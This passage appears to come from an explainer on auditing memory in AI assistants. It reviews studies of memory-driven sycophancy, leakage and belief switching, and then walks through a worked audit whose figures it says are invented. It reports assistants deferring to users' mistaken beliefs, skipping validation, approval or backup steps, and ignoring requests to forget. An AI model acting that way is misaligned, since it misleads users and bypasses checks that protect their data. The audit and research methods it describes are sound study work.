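*Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) compared six models without memory and with each of four memory systems. The test used 200 questions that called for an objective answer, and a judge model marked a reply as a failure if it deferred too much to the user's stored beliefs. The paper reports an average failure rate of 19.3% without memory and between 37.5% and 44.9% with it, though averaging the results in its table gives a slightly different range, 39.8% to 45.1%. The rates differed greatly between models. GPT-5.1's rose from 2.5% to about 8% with memory, while Qwen-3-8B's rose from 30.5% to between 76.5% and 90%.

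Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a user's traits, such as impatience, affected how an assistant used other software, for example by making it skip a validation or approval step. Failures increased with memory, but the size of the increase is unclear because the paper's introduction gives the failure rate without memory as 5.1%, while the rates in its table average 38.6%. A note that Mara likes short answers could lead an assistant to skip a backup before changing her database.

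The sycophancy questions came from *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models. The median failure rate was 97% for sycophancy and 53% for cross-domain leakage, in which a memory from one part of someone's life distorts an answer about another. GPT-5.2 did best, with failure rates of 59% for sycophancy and 4% for leakage.

Those figures come from a search for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so they don't show how often assistants fail in ordinary use. A case also counted as a failure if any of three replies went wrong. If each reply has a 50% chance of failing and the replies are independent, at least one of the three will fail 87.5% of the time.

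Using less memory can also make an assistant miss helpful information. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave models only the memories most similar to the question, average sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14% at the strictest setting, but the models failed to make full use of a helpful memory in 97% of cases, up from 20%.

### Memory changes more than one thing

The main confound in an on-off comparison is that switching memory on can also change the assistant's instructions and the length of its input. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial from September 2026, is an example. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a summary of a survey the person had completed for another, and no personal information for a third.

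The initial reluctance to take a personalised chatbot's advice appeared even in the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember yet. The researchers suggest that the chatbot's instructions on how to personalise its answers may explain the reluctance.

The trial also shows why an audit over time needs a comparison group. People felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful as the days passed, but at about the same rate in all three groups. Without the group that received no personalisation, an auditor might have attributed these changes to memory. The amount people revealed about themselves rose faster in the memory group than in the others, so memory may have had one effect that matters for user models. The trial measured people's reactions but didn't test whether the chatbot corrected mistaken beliefs about them.

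One solution is to replace the user's memories with another person's, keeping the instructions the same and the amount of text roughly the same. When Pulipaka and colleagues did this, leakage failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of their previous level, which suggests that the content of the memories caused most of them.

### When the user takes it back

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) compared memory systems with the full conversations behind them. In each conversation, a simulated user expressed a misconception about science, medicine or a moral question with a widely agreed answer. It measured how often a model that had originally answered correctly switched to the user's wrong answer.

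On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it had the full conversation. With notes from a memory system, it switched 18.1% to 41.2% of the time. On science and medicine, the rates stayed below 4%. The notes tended to include what the user had said but omit the assistant's objections. Replacing Mem0's notes with a summary that covered both sides reduced switching on the moral questions from 41.0% to 12.8%, without making the model worse at recalling facts.

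Models switched much less often when the user had accepted the assistant's correction. With Mem0, they switched 43.7% of the time if the assistant had supported the user's view, 42.1% if it had challenged the view but the user hadn't given way, and 6.9% if the user had accepted the correction. With MemOS, another memory system, the rate fell from 31.0% to 5.8% when the user accepted the correction.

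A user's retraction is therefore a strong corrective, at least when it comes early. In these tests, the user made the retraction in the same conversation, before the system had written any notes about it, but Mara is correcting a belief that her assistant has held for months and may have used in other notes. In the small tests of HabitusMem, models usually ignored requests to forget a preference, which suggests that later corrections may be less effective.

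### Checking stated confidence

The auditor can check the confidence an assistant states in much the same way as the confidence recorded for its notes. The auditor asks the assistant how likely it is that the user will make a particular choice, such as code with an explanation, records the probability, and later compares it with what the user chose. The auditor repeats this across many users.

One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A prediction of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply.

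The main confound is that the assistant can help make its own predictions come true. If it gives someone bare code for months, they may get used to it and choose it. The auditor should therefore let people see both kinds of answer before they choose.

The confidence an assistant reports may also have little effect on how it acts. If it leaves out explanations as often at 55% confidence as at 95%, making those numbers more accurate won't improve its answers.

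### Simulated users, real people and changing products

With a simulated user, the auditor knows the right answer because they wrote it. But simulated users tend to be too consistent, and their scripted messages can stop making sense, such as when one asks "why does this work?" just after the assistant has explained why. Real people behave naturally, but nobody knows for certain what they want, and that may include the people themselves. Simulated users are therefore better for testing whether an assistant responds to evidence, and real people are better for testing whether its conclusions are true.

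The speed of an audit may also affect its results. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and they couldn't rule out that YouTube would have reacted differently at normal speed. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes a slower method, in which auditors signal an interest, wait a day and then follow the recommendations for 15 days. Auditors of assistants may also need to wait, because a background process like dreaming can take time to update the memory.

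The longer an audit runs, the more likely the company is to change the product during it. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier audits of the platform were hard to reproduce and that their findings didn't stay valid for long. Running all the accounts at the same time helps, because an update then affects every group. The update can still distort a recovery time, so the auditor should start some new accounts halfway through and check whether they behave as the first ones did.

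### An audit of Mara's assistant

Suppose Mara lets an auditor use her chats, and the company agrees to copy her assistant's memory. The auditor writes 100 ordinary coding requests that don't mention explanations and sends each one to a fresh copy, so that it can't affect later ones. Two people record whether each answer explains the code, without knowing which version of the assistant wrote it. All the results here are invented.

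The auditor first switches memory off. The assistant explains its code in 72 of 100 answers without memory and in 34 with it. Allowing for chance, the true difference is probably between 25 and 51 percentage points. Mara has said she likes explanations, so memory should have made them more frequent. When the auditor replaces her notes with another user's, the assistant explains its code in 71 answers, so the cause is something in Mara's notes.

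Next, the auditor removes the notes about Mara one at a time. Only removing "experienced developer" makes a clear difference. Without it, the assistant explains 75 answers. Mara's correction had removed the line about bare code but left the description the assistant had based on it.

To test whether the assistant tends to hold on to first impressions, the auditor creates new accounts with her hurried evening and two "why?" conversations in different orders. The assistant includes an explanation in 41 of 100 answers when the evening comes first and in 74 when it comes last. A preference for recent evidence would have produced the opposite pattern.

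The auditor then measures the recovery time. Half of the new accounts start with the hurried evening and half with a neutral session of the same length. All continue with "why?" sessions on separate days. The auditor decides in advance to count a gap of less than 10 points as recovery.

| "Why?" sessions so far | Answers explained after a hurried start | Answers explained after a neutral start |
|---|---|---|
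| 0 | 22% | 70% |
| 2 | 41% | 76% |
| 4 | 55% | 80% |
| 6 | 68% | 81% |
| 8 | 77% | 80% |

The gap first falls below 10 points at the eighth session, or after about two months for someone who visits once a week. An ideal learner would have revised its belief after one session. With 100 answers in each group, the final gap of 3 points has a margin of error of about 11 points, so even eight sessions may not be enough. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 520 answers per group.

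To check the assistant's confidence, the auditor recruits 200 volunteers. For 60 of them, the assistant estimates a 90% chance that the person prefers bare code. A few weeks later, on a day when they aren't busy, these 60 see an answer with and without an explanation and choose one. Only 39 of the 60 (65%) choose bare code. The assistant's Brier score for this group is 0.29, and it would have been 0.23 if the assistant had estimated 65%.

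The company changes the system so that when a user corrects a belief, it also reviews every note based on that belief. The system now also counts requests from one evening as a single observation. The auditor repeats the tests with new requests, in case the company has tuned the system to the old ones. Mara's assistant now explains 84 of 100 answers, and the recovery time for new accounts falls to two sessions.

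A system that forgot everything would also recover quickly, so the auditor checks that the assistant still remembers Mara's programming language. Another test account asks for bare code on ten unhurried days and then asks "why?" once. The assistant correctly keeps giving it bare code by default.

In March, the auditor asks Mara to change something in one of her programs without help. If she can't, the assistant may have learned that she wants explanations but not how to write ones she can use.
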